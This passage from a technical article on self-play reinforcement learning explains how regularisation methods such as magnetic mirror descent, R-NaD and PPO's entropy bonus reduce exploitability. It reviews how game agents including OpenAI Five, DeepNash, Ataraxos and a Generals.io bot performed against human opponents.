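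*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) has the closest test of unfamiliar play. It pairs trained agents with partners that sometimes act at random and with partners trained by other algorithms. One task is a version of Stag Hunt, in which hunting a stag gives the highest reward but only works if both players cooperate, while hunting a hare is safe. More risk-averse agents chose the hare. They gave up some reward with their usual partners but did much better with unreliable or unfamiliar ones. The same trade-off appeared in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Both games reward cooperation, so an unfamiliar partner has no reason to search for an agent's weaknesses.

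## Can a single self-play learner become hard to exploit without a pool?

In small games, a single self-play learner can become much harder to exploit if every update also pulls its policy towards a reference policy, which stops the cycling. In the largest comparison based on exact exploitability, PPO with a strong pull produced less exploitable agents than two methods that train against pools of past policies. Those agents still had clear weaknesses, and researchers can't measure exact exploitability in large games.

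### A pull towards a fixed policy

Under the multiplicative weights update, the 50/30/20 rock-paper-scissors agent circled the equilibrium in ever wider swings. *Magnetic mirror descent* (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and others introduced in 2023, adds one term to that rule. Rudolph and colleagues give the update as

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)}{\eta}\right].$$

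Here $q(a)$ is the average payoff of action $a$ against the current opponent. The quantity $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$ measures how far $\pi$ is from $\rho$, and it is zero when the two are equal. The three terms do different jobs:

- The expected payoff moves probability towards actions that currently pay well.
- The term with $\alpha$ pulls the policy towards $\rho$, a reference policy called the *magnet*. A larger $\alpha$ makes the pull stronger.
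- The term with $\eta$ keeps the new policy close to the current one. A larger step size $\eta$ allows a bigger move.

With $\alpha = 0$, this is exactly the multiplicative weights update. If the magnet is uniform, meaning that it gives every action the same probability, the solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \left(\pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

The rule therefore makes the usual multiplicative weights update, raises each probability to a power below 1, and rescales. The power flattens the policy because it increases small probabilities relative to large ones.

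Take the 50/30/20 agent with step size 1 and strength 0.2. The multiplicative weights update gives 0.443, 0.397 and 0.160. Raising these to the power 1/1.2 and rescaling gives about 0.427 for rock, 0.390 for paper and 0.183 for scissors. The product of the three probabilities rises from 0.0300 to 0.0305, towards its equilibrium value of 0.0370. Without the pull, it fell to 0.0282. Further updates give the following:

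| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product | Exploitability | Exploitability without the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.0300 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 42.7% | 39.0% | 18.3% | 0.0305 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 27.2% | 49.3% | 23.5% | 0.0315 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 30.0% | 24.6% | 45.4% | 0.0335 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 44.2% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 0.0342 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The agent's most likely action still changes from rock to paper to scissors and back, but the swings shrink. After 100 updates, the latest policy's exploitability is below 0.01, so the designer doesn't have to average the policies from the whole of training.

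The pull has to be strong enough for the step size. Close to the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each update multiplies the policy's distance from it by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

The numerator is the outward drift of the multiplicative weights update, and the denominator is the effect of the pull. With step size 1 and strength 0.2, the factor is 0.96, so the policy spirals inwards. With strength 0.1, it is 1.05, and the policy moves away from the equilibrium. Keeping strength 0.1 but halving the step size to 0.5 lowers the factor to 0.99, so the policy spirals inwards again. A designer who adds a weak pull and keeps large steps may therefore see cycling and wrongly conclude that regularisation doesn't work.

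### What a fixed pull costs

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the pull toward a uniform magnet does not move the policy away from equilibrium, because the equilibrium is itself uniform. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the equilibrium becomes 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. With a uniform magnet and strength 0.2, learning then settles at 28.9% rock, 48.7% paper and 22.4% scissors, and a best response wins an average of 0.065 per round against that policy.

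At such a resting point, the policy satisfies

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}.$$

An action can keep more probability than the magnet gives it only if its expected payoff is above average. At the true equilibrium, all three actions have the same expected payoff, so the magnet would pull paper's probability from 50% towards a third.

Weakening the pull brings the resting point closer to the equilibrium. In this game, the exploitability is 0.017 at strength 0.05 and about 0.003 at strength 0.01. But a weaker pull slows learning. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, even with the best step size, halving the distance to the equilibrium takes about 12 updates at strength 0.2 and about 4,600 at strength 0.01. Designers can start with a strong pull and reduce it over time, or keep it strong and move the magnet.

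### Moving the reference policy

*Regularised Nash dynamics* (R-NaD), which DeepMind researchers used for the board game Stratego, moves the reference policy in stages:

1. Fix a reference policy $\rho$.
2. Change the rewards so that a player pays a penalty of $\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$ for each action it takes, and its opponent receives that amount. The game stays zero-sum.
3. Train by self-play until the policy settles.
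4. Make the settled policy the new reference, and repeat.

Once the reference is close to the equilibrium, a pull towards it does little harm. The version of rock-paper-scissors with the double-value rock shows how quickly this can work. The strength is 0.2 throughout:

| Times the reference has moved | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 28.9% | 48.7% | 22.4% | 0.065 |
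| 1 | 24.9% | 51.1% | 24.0% | 0.013 |
| 2 | 24.7% | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.008 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 0.002 |

These figures assume that each stage settles completely. A neural network learning from noisy games only settles approximately, and the designer has to decide how long to wait before moving the reference. A reference that moves too soon may follow the policy around the cycle instead of restraining it. EMAgnet, the method from the Footsies experiments, moves its reference continuously instead of in stages.

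### PPO has the same three parts

For $n$ actions and a uniform magnet,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\text{uniform}) = \log n - S(\pi),$$

where $S$ is the entropy. Since $\log n$ is a constant, penalising the distance from the uniform policy is the same as paying an entropy bonus with coefficient $\alpha$. PPO already has such a bonus. It also raises the probability of well-paid actions, and its clipping limits the size of an update, as MMD's last term does.

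This similarity led Rudolph and colleagues to propose the policy gradient hypothesis, that in two-player zero-sum games with imperfect information, well-tuned methods such as PPO do at least as well as learners built on more specialised game theory. Many researchers had assumed the opposite, because plain self-play can cycle, and PPO usually appeared in their papers as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had been poorly tuned. Researchers have little incentive to make a baseline look good, and those who expect PPO to fail may stop tuning it early. In non-transitive games, those who tune by direct matches also get misleading results.

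### Seven methods, five games and 7,000 runs

To test the hypothesis, they compared seven methods:

- **PPO, MMD and PPG.** PPG, or *phasic policy gradient*, is a relative of PPO that trains the policy and the value estimate in partly separate phases. The MMD program was the PPO program with one extra term that penalises distance from the previous policy.
- **R-NaD**, with its moving reference.
- **NFSP and PSRO**, which learn from pools or averages of past policies.
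- **ESCHER**, a neural-network version of *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). CFR works out how much better each action would have done at every information state and shifts play towards the better ones. Its average policy approaches an equilibrium.

The games were Liar's Dice, two versions of Dark Hex and two versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, for which their software computes exact exploitability. Every method used a network with three layers of 512 units and trained for 10 million steps per run.

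In the tuning stage, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method in each game. They multiplied most default values by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 5 × 7 × 50 × 3 = 5,250 runs. The best of 50 combinations does well partly by luck, so they reran the top five for each method and game with ten new seeds. This evaluation stage added 1,750 runs. The two stages together used more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

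PPO, MMD and PPG had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most games. In Dark Hex, several of its settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others. ESCHER was not competitive in any game.

Direct matches between tuned policies gave a similar ranking. The table shows PPO's average result against five of the other methods, with each side moving first in half of the games:

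| Game | Against MMD | Against PPG | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.32 | +0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.22 | +0.52 | +0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.33 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.28 |

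R-NaD came close to the three policy-gradient methods in some of its matches and lost to them in others.

### Less exploitable, but not safe

PPO, MMD and PPG agents may still have weaknesses even though their results against each other are near zero. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD program against earlier published results, its exploitability after 10 million steps was about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. Hex has no draws, so 0.20 means that a best response wins 60% of its games. Exploiters won 90% or more of their games against agents in Street Fighter II, so the MMD agent was much harder to exploit, but its board has only nine cells.

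Much lower exploitability is possible in these games. Rudolph and colleagues also ran methods that store a separate entry for every information state and traverse the whole game at each iteration. One of these, a version of CFR, reached 0.0004 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.001 in Abrupt Dark Hex after 512 iterations. The trained networks' remaining weakness therefore comes from the learning rather than the rules of the game.

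Classical fictitious play, with exact best responses, did much worse than CFR over the same 512 iterations. Its exploitability was 0.10 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 0.19 in Abrupt Dark Hex and 0.29 in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. This supports one of the main criticisms of pool methods, that they need a great many best responses.

### How much randomness to reward

The entropy coefficient was one of the settings that mattered most for the policy-gradient methods. An earlier version of the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, from 2025, covered four games and 5,600 runs. Averaged over those runs, exploitability was lowest with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults for PPO in widely used software are much smaller:

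| Software library | Default entropy coefficient |
|---|---|
| Stable Baselines, RLlib | 0 |
| CleanRL | 0.001 or 0.01 |
| OpenSpiel, PufferLib | 0.01 |
| RL-Games, Tianshou | 0 or 0.01 |

The final version, with all five games, reached the same conclusion. So a researcher who runs PPO with default settings in a game of this kind will probably get a much more exploitable agent than PPO can produce. This may explain some of the method's poor reputation. It also fits the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, whose PPO agent cycled in repeated rock-paper-scissors despite a small entropy bonus. The Street Fighter II agents had no entropy bonus, so their losses aren't evidence against strongly regularised PPO.

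The sweep covered coefficients from about 0.006 to 0.4, which excluded zero and the smallest default. The effect of a given coefficient also depends on the scale of the rewards. The PPO program rescaled its advantages in each batch, so a coefficient of 0.2 there is not equivalent to a strength of 0.2 in the rock-paper-scissors example.

In the 2025 version, Rudolph and colleagues doubt that such large coefficients suit every game. Long games are one reason. If the bonus makes an agent choose a losing move 1% of the time, the agent gets through 5 moves without making one in 95% of games, but through 100 moves in only 37%. The Generals.io agent, which played much longer games, started with a coefficient of 0.05 and reduced it during training.

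### Does the bonus prepare an agent for strangers?

Besides damping cycles, an entropy bonus makes the agent's copies less predictable. This helps somewhat with self-play's other two weaknesses, the lack of practice in rare situations and the lack of reward for preparing.

The earlier situation, which arises only after seven unusual moves by the opponent, comes up 128 times as often if a larger bonus raises the copy's probability of making each move from 10% to 20%.

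The formula for the resting point shows how often a copy will try an inferior plan. With a uniform magnet and strength 0.2, an action whose payoff is 0.5 below the best action's has $e^{-0.5/0.2}$, or about 8%, of the best action's probability. At strength 0.01, it has $e^{-50}$, which is effectively zero. In the strategy game with the early attack, a strong bonus could keep the attack common enough for the agent to learn the defence.

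An entropy bonus works much less well for plans that need several bad-looking moves in a row. If three such moves each have a probability of 8%, all three occur together in about one game in 2,000. The cyclic attack on KataGo takes more than a hundred moves, so random deviations would almost never produce it. An exploiter can find such a plan because its training rewards each improvement to it, whereas an entropy bonus rewards all deviations equally.

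### How far the comparison reaches

Rudolph and colleagues say their experiments support the hypothesis but do not establish it. Four of the five games are variations on placing pieces on a 3×3 board, and even among the five, the ranking of the methods differed somewhat. They tested only one method based on CFR and only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of later variants. The rival methods may have better settings outside the range they searched. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods would keep improving after 10 million steps, so a longer test could change the ranking.

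The limit on training steps matters most for PSRO, which has to divide its steps among many separate policies. Rudolph and colleagues tested giving each new policy up to 20 times as much training without raising the total number of steps. In Abrupt Dark Hex, the exploitability reached by the best tenth of settings rose from 0.75 to 0.93, and results also got worse in the other three board games, probably because each run had time to add fewer policies to the pool. Longer training per policy therefore didn't help at 10 million steps, but this test can't show how PSRO would perform with a billion.

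R-NaD may have been at a similar disadvantage. Its default settings used batches of 256 and moved the reference on a schedule of 50,000, which OpenSpiel's program counts in batches. Ten million steps make at most about 39,000 batches of 256, so a run with the default settings would have ended before the reference moved. The sweep included smaller batches and shorter schedules, so the reference would have moved in some runs. Even so, the results are weak evidence of how R-NaD performs in the long training runs its designers built it for.

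The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a pool, because the learners inside NFSP and PSRO were *deep Q-networks*, which estimate the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly as PPO does. PPO alone did better than these methods, but a designer could also train PPO with a strong entropy bonus inside a pool, which might do better still.

The researchers who ran the comparison had some stake in its outcome. One of them, Sokota, led the development of MMD, and the team itself tuned the methods it expected to lose. On the other hand, another member, Gabriele Farina, had helped develop ESCHER. The team took most of the programs from public sources, gave every method the same number of trials, and published every run along with the code, so the designers of a rival method can rerun the test with their own settings.

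### What theory guarantees

Experiments can't rule out that a regularised learner will start cycling later or in another game. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that at least one of the policies produced during self-play training comes close to a regularised equilibrium. The proof doesn't guarantee that the last policy is close, so a designer would still have to find one that is.

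Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved the stronger result that the last policies approach an equilibrium. They cover three versions of regularised policy gradient. One of them, *natural policy gradient*, is closely related to PPO. Its update, apart from a correction that stops probabilities from becoming too small, is

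$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta Q_\tau(a)},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the regularisation and $Q_\tau$ is the value of an action with the regularisation included. Like MMD with a uniform magnet, it flattens the old policy and then favours the actions that pay well. For small steps, the two rules are nearly the same in a one-move game.

The difficulty in games with several moves is that a policy's average result is a complicated function of its probabilities. A learner that follows the slope might get stuck where every small change makes things worse but a large change would help. Kalogiannis and Farina rule this out by describing each policy through the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, the vectors $x$ and $y$ that also serve to compute exploitability. In those terms the average result is simply $x^{\top}Ay$, which has no false peaks. The two descriptions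 correspond smoothly as long as the player reaches every information state often enough. With regularisation, this gives an inequality of the form

$$\text{distance from the best possible score} \;\le\; C \times (\text{slope})^2,$$

for a fixed opponent and some constant $C$. If the slope is nearly zero, the policy must be nearly the best response in the regularised game.

The players then take turns to update, and one of them learns faster. The fast player stays close to a best response to whatever the slow player does, so the slow player improves its result against a near-best response rather than against an equally naive copy of itself.

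The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The game is finite and zero-sum, with two players who never forget what they have seen or done.
- The policy has a separate parameter for every action at every information state, so it isn't a neural network.
- Every action keeps at least a small fixed probability.
- At the start of each game, each player has a small chance of picking one of its own information states at random and playing the actions that lead towards it.
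- The players update in turn, with suitable step sizes and large enough batches of games.

The rule about random information states directly addresses the problem of rare situations. Reaching them still depends on the opponent's moves and on chance, but the learner's usual play no longer prevents it.

Under these conditions, the number of updates needed to come within a chosen error of an equilibrium is at most a polynomial in the size of the game and the inverse of the error. This guarantee is meaningful for small games, but "size" includes a factor of $2^D$, where $D$ is the greatest number of moves in a game. The factor is about a million for 20 moves and has 151 digits for 500. Kalogiannis and Farina expect that better analysis can improve the bound.

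PPO as used in self-play breaks several of these conditions. It uses a neural network, clips its updates, and usually trains the same network from both seats at once. Kalogiannis and Farina point out that MMD also has no proof of convergence in these games, although it works well in practice. They tested natural policy gradient on two small poker games, Liar's Dice, and a 2×2 version of Abrupt Dark Hex, including variants with a shrinking pull and a moving reference policy. Exploitability fell over time, and the results compared well with those of CFR and MMD.

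## How have self-play agents fared against the public?

Self-play agents have won most of their games against the public, and the strongest recent ones have beaten leading players who had dozens or hundreds of attempts. But players found tricks that beat OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot, and a few teams beat its successor repeatedly. The papers on the recent Stratego and Generals.io agents don't report training an exploiter against them, so the human results are the best available evidence of how well these agents handle unfamiliar opponents.

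### Dota 2 in 2017 and 2019

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's first bot, from 2017, played a one-on-one version so well that one professional, Sumail, called it unbeatable. OpenAI set the bot up at The International, the game's annual championship, and let people try to beat it by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* reports that they played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit.

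One way to beat OpenAI's bot was creep pulling. Creeps are weak computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base. A player could repeatedly lure the bot's creeps into a chase just as they appeared, deep in the bot's territory, until dozens were following. OpenAI explains that the bot could get confused in situations very different from its training. The professional Pajkatt won with a more ordinary tactic, baiting the bot into a fight and then healing with items that included a magic wand. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against someone who had a wand so early.

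OpenAI Five, the successor, played the five-against-five game and trained with PPO against a mix of its current and past policies. After it beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI opened it to the public in an event called Arena, partly to find out whether clever strategies could beat it too. In just over three days, OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Packt Hub reports that the humans abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%.

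A few human teams beat the bot repeatedly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row, so four teams account for at least 19 of the bot's 42 losses. Luck is very unlikely to explain this, because if humans had the same 0.6% chance of winning every game, the chance of a run of three wins during the event would be at most about 1 in 700.

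These teams either were much stronger than the average visitor or had found something that worked more than once, and we can't tell which from the results alone. Skill was clearly part of it, since the first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. GamesBeat gives a 24% win rate for teams that won at least once, but selecting teams by their wins inflates that figure.

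Teams had little time to practise. Alpha Red's win took 45 minutes, and a team playing games of that length non-stop could have fitted in only about 100.

### DeepNash on Gravon

Stratego is a two-player board game on a 10×10 grid. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and then the players take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces' ranks, and the weaker piece usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways, whereas a Texas hold'em opponent can hold only 1,326 hands.

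DeepMind's Stratego agent, DeepNash, learned by self-play with R-NaD, the method with a moving reference policy. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) found that the trained network still gave small probabilities to obvious blunders. A patient opponent could benefit by avoiding battles and making harmless moves until DeepNash blundered. The designers therefore dropped any move with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities.

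Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked on the project, looked for weaknesses in successive versions. His testing led to another filter, which checks two moves ahead and removes moves that seem bad even under favourable assumptions about the opponent's hidden pieces. A third fix helped the agent keep track of what earlier moves had revealed. Neither the lookahead filter nor the memory fix significantly raised DeepNash's win rate against a version of itself without them, but both seemed to prevent mistakes against people. Self-play tests alone would have given the designers little reason to add either.

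In April 2022, DeepNash played for two weeks on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. It won 42 of 50 ranked games and reached third place in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, call DeepNash's play "very hard for an opponent to exploit" and cite the all-time ranking in support.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that the Gravon games tested this. The opponents didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for tricks that work on programs. They also didn't know that its strategy was fixed, so they couldn't be sure that a weakness they found would still be there later. Most strong players had already left the platform, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only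 25 people.

These critics built a rival agent, but later results support their criticism. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

### Ataraxos, a cheaper and stronger Stratego agent

The rival agent, Ataraxos, cost far less to train. *Nature* published the work in 2026. Sokota and colleagues estimated the cost of DeepNash in this table from what one of its developers remembered about the length of the training run.

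| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's AI chips for 2–3 months | 16 H100 graphics processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Search during play | two-move check for blunders | 1,000 playouts, 40 moves deep |
| World championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

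Ataraxos trained against its current policy or a very recent one. Its objective combined PPO's clipping with a pull towards a fixed reference policy, as in MMD. Both the pull and the update size started large and shrank during training, and the coefficient of the pull on its moves fell from 0.05 to about 0.002. When the pull weakened too quickly, the policy lost its randomness, struggled to learn more and often became easy to exploit. In the final run, later versions generally beat earlier ones, so there was little sign of cycling.

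The agent also searches before each move. A second network, the *belief network*, samples possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. The program tries every legal move in these imagined positions, plays on with its own network controlling both sides, and averages the network's estimates of where the games have led. Let $\hat q(a)$ be this average for move $a$, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Ataraxos then draws its move at random with probabilities

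$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \left[e^{\hat q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{0.002}\,\pi_\theta(a)^{0.02}\right]^{1/0.022},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the network's own policy and $\rho$ is the reference policy. Suppose both policies give two moves equal probability, and the search rates one of them 0.02 higher, which is worth one percentage point in win rate. That move becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other.

In the playouts, the opponent plays as Ataraxos would, but a stranger may play differently. The factor $\pi_\theta(a)^{0.02}$ limits the resulting error by keeping the choice of move close to the network's own policy. With this factor, search raised the agent's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. Without it, search lowered the rating to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that search without the factor adapts to quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

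### Beating the best Stratego player

Ataraxos's main test was 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Sokota and colleagues told him that the agent would not adapt, and they spread the games over three weeks to give him time to prepare. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4.

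This was a much better test than the games on Gravon, because a very strong opponent knew what to look for and had a reason to try. But 20 games offer limited practice, especially in Stratego. Ataraxos arranges its pieces differently from game to game and chooses its moves partly at random, so an opponent can't just repeat a line of play that worked before.

Niemeijer had more practice in Barrage, a version of the game with 8 pieces on each side. A Barrage network without search won their first series of 50 games by 26 to 21, with 3 draws. A version with search then won the second series by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. The two versions used the same network to arrange their pieces and had similar styles, so Niemeijer could apply lessons from the first series to the second. The margin still grew, but the second opponent was also stronger, so practice may have helped.

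### From a narrow style to first place in Generals.io

In Generals.io, a strategy game on a partly hidden grid, people can play against a fixed agent for months. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports that self-play training always led an earlier agent to an extremely aggressive style. That agent entered the top 100 on the public ladder, but it lost to people who could hold off its attacks and slowly pull ahead. Its designers broadened its play with intermediate rewards and a pool of three past versions.

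Straka and colleagues trained the 2026 agent with PPO against its current policy only. They halved the time per iteration by updating the network on only the quarter of decisions with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative.

They entered one fixed version of the agent on the ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026, using two accounts. It came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with this period and won 877 of 1,069 rated games against humans, or 82%. It ran on a laptop and needed about 32 milliseconds to choose a move. The table shows its record against players of different ratings and against the two highest-rated humans, whose rows include 15 games played after the two months:

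| Opponent | Games | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans rated below 80 | 346 | 306 | 88% |
| Humans rated 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 84% |
| Humans rated 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 80% |
| Humans rated 100 or more | 158 | 110 | 70% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 189 | 74% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 32 | 64% |

The community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time.

Players can't see most of the board, so even a perfect agent would lose some games to opponents who guessed well. Losing 18% of games to humans is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a weakness. A player who had found a reliable trick against the agent should have an unusually good record. In the two months, 24 opponents played the agent at least ten times, and none won half of their games. The best record was 9 wins in 21 games.

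A player who discovered a trick late could still have a poor overall record. But the same version of the agent won 12 of its 15 later games against the top two players, which continued until 20 September. Neither player seems to have found a reliable way to beat it in more than five months, though 15 games is a small sample.

### Averaging the parameters

The version that Straka and colleagues deployed was not the final network from training but a running average of the network's parameters. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after iteration $t$, the average is

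$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t.$$

Training continues from $\theta_t$, so the average doesn't affect later updates. The last 1,000 iterations make up about 63% of the average, and older ones count for progressively less.

Straka and colleagues suggest this might help because the average smooths out abrupt changes from single updates and may also preserve responses to opponents that the latest policy no longer meets in self-play.

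Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner cycles through strategies, and its parameters are the logarithms of its three action probabilities. One version plays rock 80% of the time, a later one paper, and a third scissors, and each plays the other two actions 10% of the time each. A best response to any one of them wins 0.7 per round on average. Averaging the three sets of parameters and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1 gives a policy that plays each action a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

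Averaging works only if it covers the whole cycle. If it covered only the first two versions, a best response would still win about 0.27 per round. In a large network, averaging parameters also isn't the same as averaging policies, so the result that average play approaches an equilibrium doesn't apply. The averaged network may lose responses that earlier versions had learned.

Straka and colleagues matched the averaged network against the latest one from the same iteration, in 500 games at each of 39 points in three training runs. The average was weaker for the first few thousand iterations, when it still contained a lot of the untrained network. From iteration 4,000 on, it was ahead at every point in every run, by an average of 65 Elo, equivalent to winning about 59% of games. By iteration 39,000, the lead had fallen to 32 Elo, or about 55% of games.

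This is good evidence that averaging makes the agent stronger with almost no extra computation. It is weak evidence that the average retains responses learned earlier in training, because the only opponent was the latest network from the same run. Matches against much older versions or new exploiters would test that more directly. Sokota and colleagues also deployed averaged parameters. Against a fixed opponent, they found that the average did as well as the latest network or better, and varied less between training runs. Smoothing alone could explain both results.

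### How much practice did people get?

Even the most persistent human opponents played far fewer games than a trained exploiter does:

| Agent | How long people could play it | Most games reported for one opponent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | just over 3 days | at least 10 |
| DeepNash on Gravon | 2 weeks | not reported |
| Ataraxos, full Stratego | 3 weeks | 20 |
| Ataraxos, Barrage | not reported | 100, against two versions |
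| Generals.io agent | over 5 months | 256 |

A typical ranked game of Generals.io lasts a little over three minutes, so 256 games take about 14 hours. The cyclic exploiter that beat KataGo played about a million training games.

People can learn much more from each game than a PPO exploiter does. Visitors to one event found three ways of beating the 2017 Dota 2 bot in only about 1,000 games. But people can miss a weakness for years, as they did with KataGo until a trained exploiter found the cyclic attack.

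None of the recent agents has faced a trained exploiter, as far as their designers report. Perolat and colleagues considered estimating a best response during training intractable in Stratego, and their preprint describes no exploiter trained against the finished agent, DeepNash. The papers on Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent and their supplements don't report one either. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, which rules out a new test of the original agent.

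Testing the Generals.io agent by training an exploiter against it looks practical. The agent took 672 hours of graphics-processor time to train. By the upper estimate, the cyclic exploiter took 14% as much compute to train as KataGo. At that ratio, an exploiter for the Generals.io agent would take about 94 hours on one graphics processor. Straka and colleagues have released the training code and a simulator that runs over 40 million turns per second.

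## Should an agent adapt to the opponent during play?

Adapting can win much more from a weak opponent, but it gives up some of the protection of an equilibrium policy. In small two-player games, an agent can calculate and limit this risk. Agents trained to adapt have done better than a fixed equilibrium policy against some unfamiliar opponents but not others, and a deceptive opponent can exploit their adaptation.

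### Safety against profit

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy earns an average of 0 per round against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper earns 1. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win 1 per round. Real opponents have habits worth exploiting. According to the essay *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, 35% of people open with rock, and the best programs win about 80% of their matches against other programs.

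Designers of very strong agents have usually chosen safe play over adapting to the opponent. Obscuro is a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) explains that Obscuro deliberately does not try to model its opponent. In one position, it chooses a tactic that wins at once at least half the time but otherwise leaves it well behind. Against a much weaker player, a quieter move might win more often.

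An agent can sometimes adapt to its opponent without taking on risk, because a game can have several equilibrium policies. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) gives the example of Tic-Tac-Toe, where a player can pick whichever sound opening a particular opponent handles badly. Larger gains from adapting usually require some risk.

### Trusting a model only partly

The simplest way to adapt is to build a model of the opponent and play a best response to it. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tried this against seven programs for limit Texas hold'em, typically using 5 million observed hands per model. The best responses did well against the programs they were designed for and badly against most others.

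Their alternative, the *restricted Nash response*, works as follows:

1. Build a model of the opponent.
2. Choose a number $p$ that expresses how far to trust it.
3. Define a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play whatever is best against the agent. The agent can't see which case applies.
4. Compute an equilibrium of the modified game and play the agent's side of it.

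Suppose the model is an opponent who always plays rock. The agent then maximises $p$ times its winnings from rock, minus $1-p$ times its own exploitability:

| Trust in the model, $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Winnings from always-rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | always paper | 1 | 1 |

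The middle policy earns two-thirds of the maximum profit at a third of the maximum risk. Johanson and colleagues found similar bargains in poker. They chose $p$ so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand, as measured in a simplified version of the game. The table shows the results for A60, a very weak program, in the same units:

| Policy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs | Worst result |
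|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | +2,170 | −472 | −701 |
| Restricted Nash response | +582 | +7 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium policy | +93 | +51 | 0 |

For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

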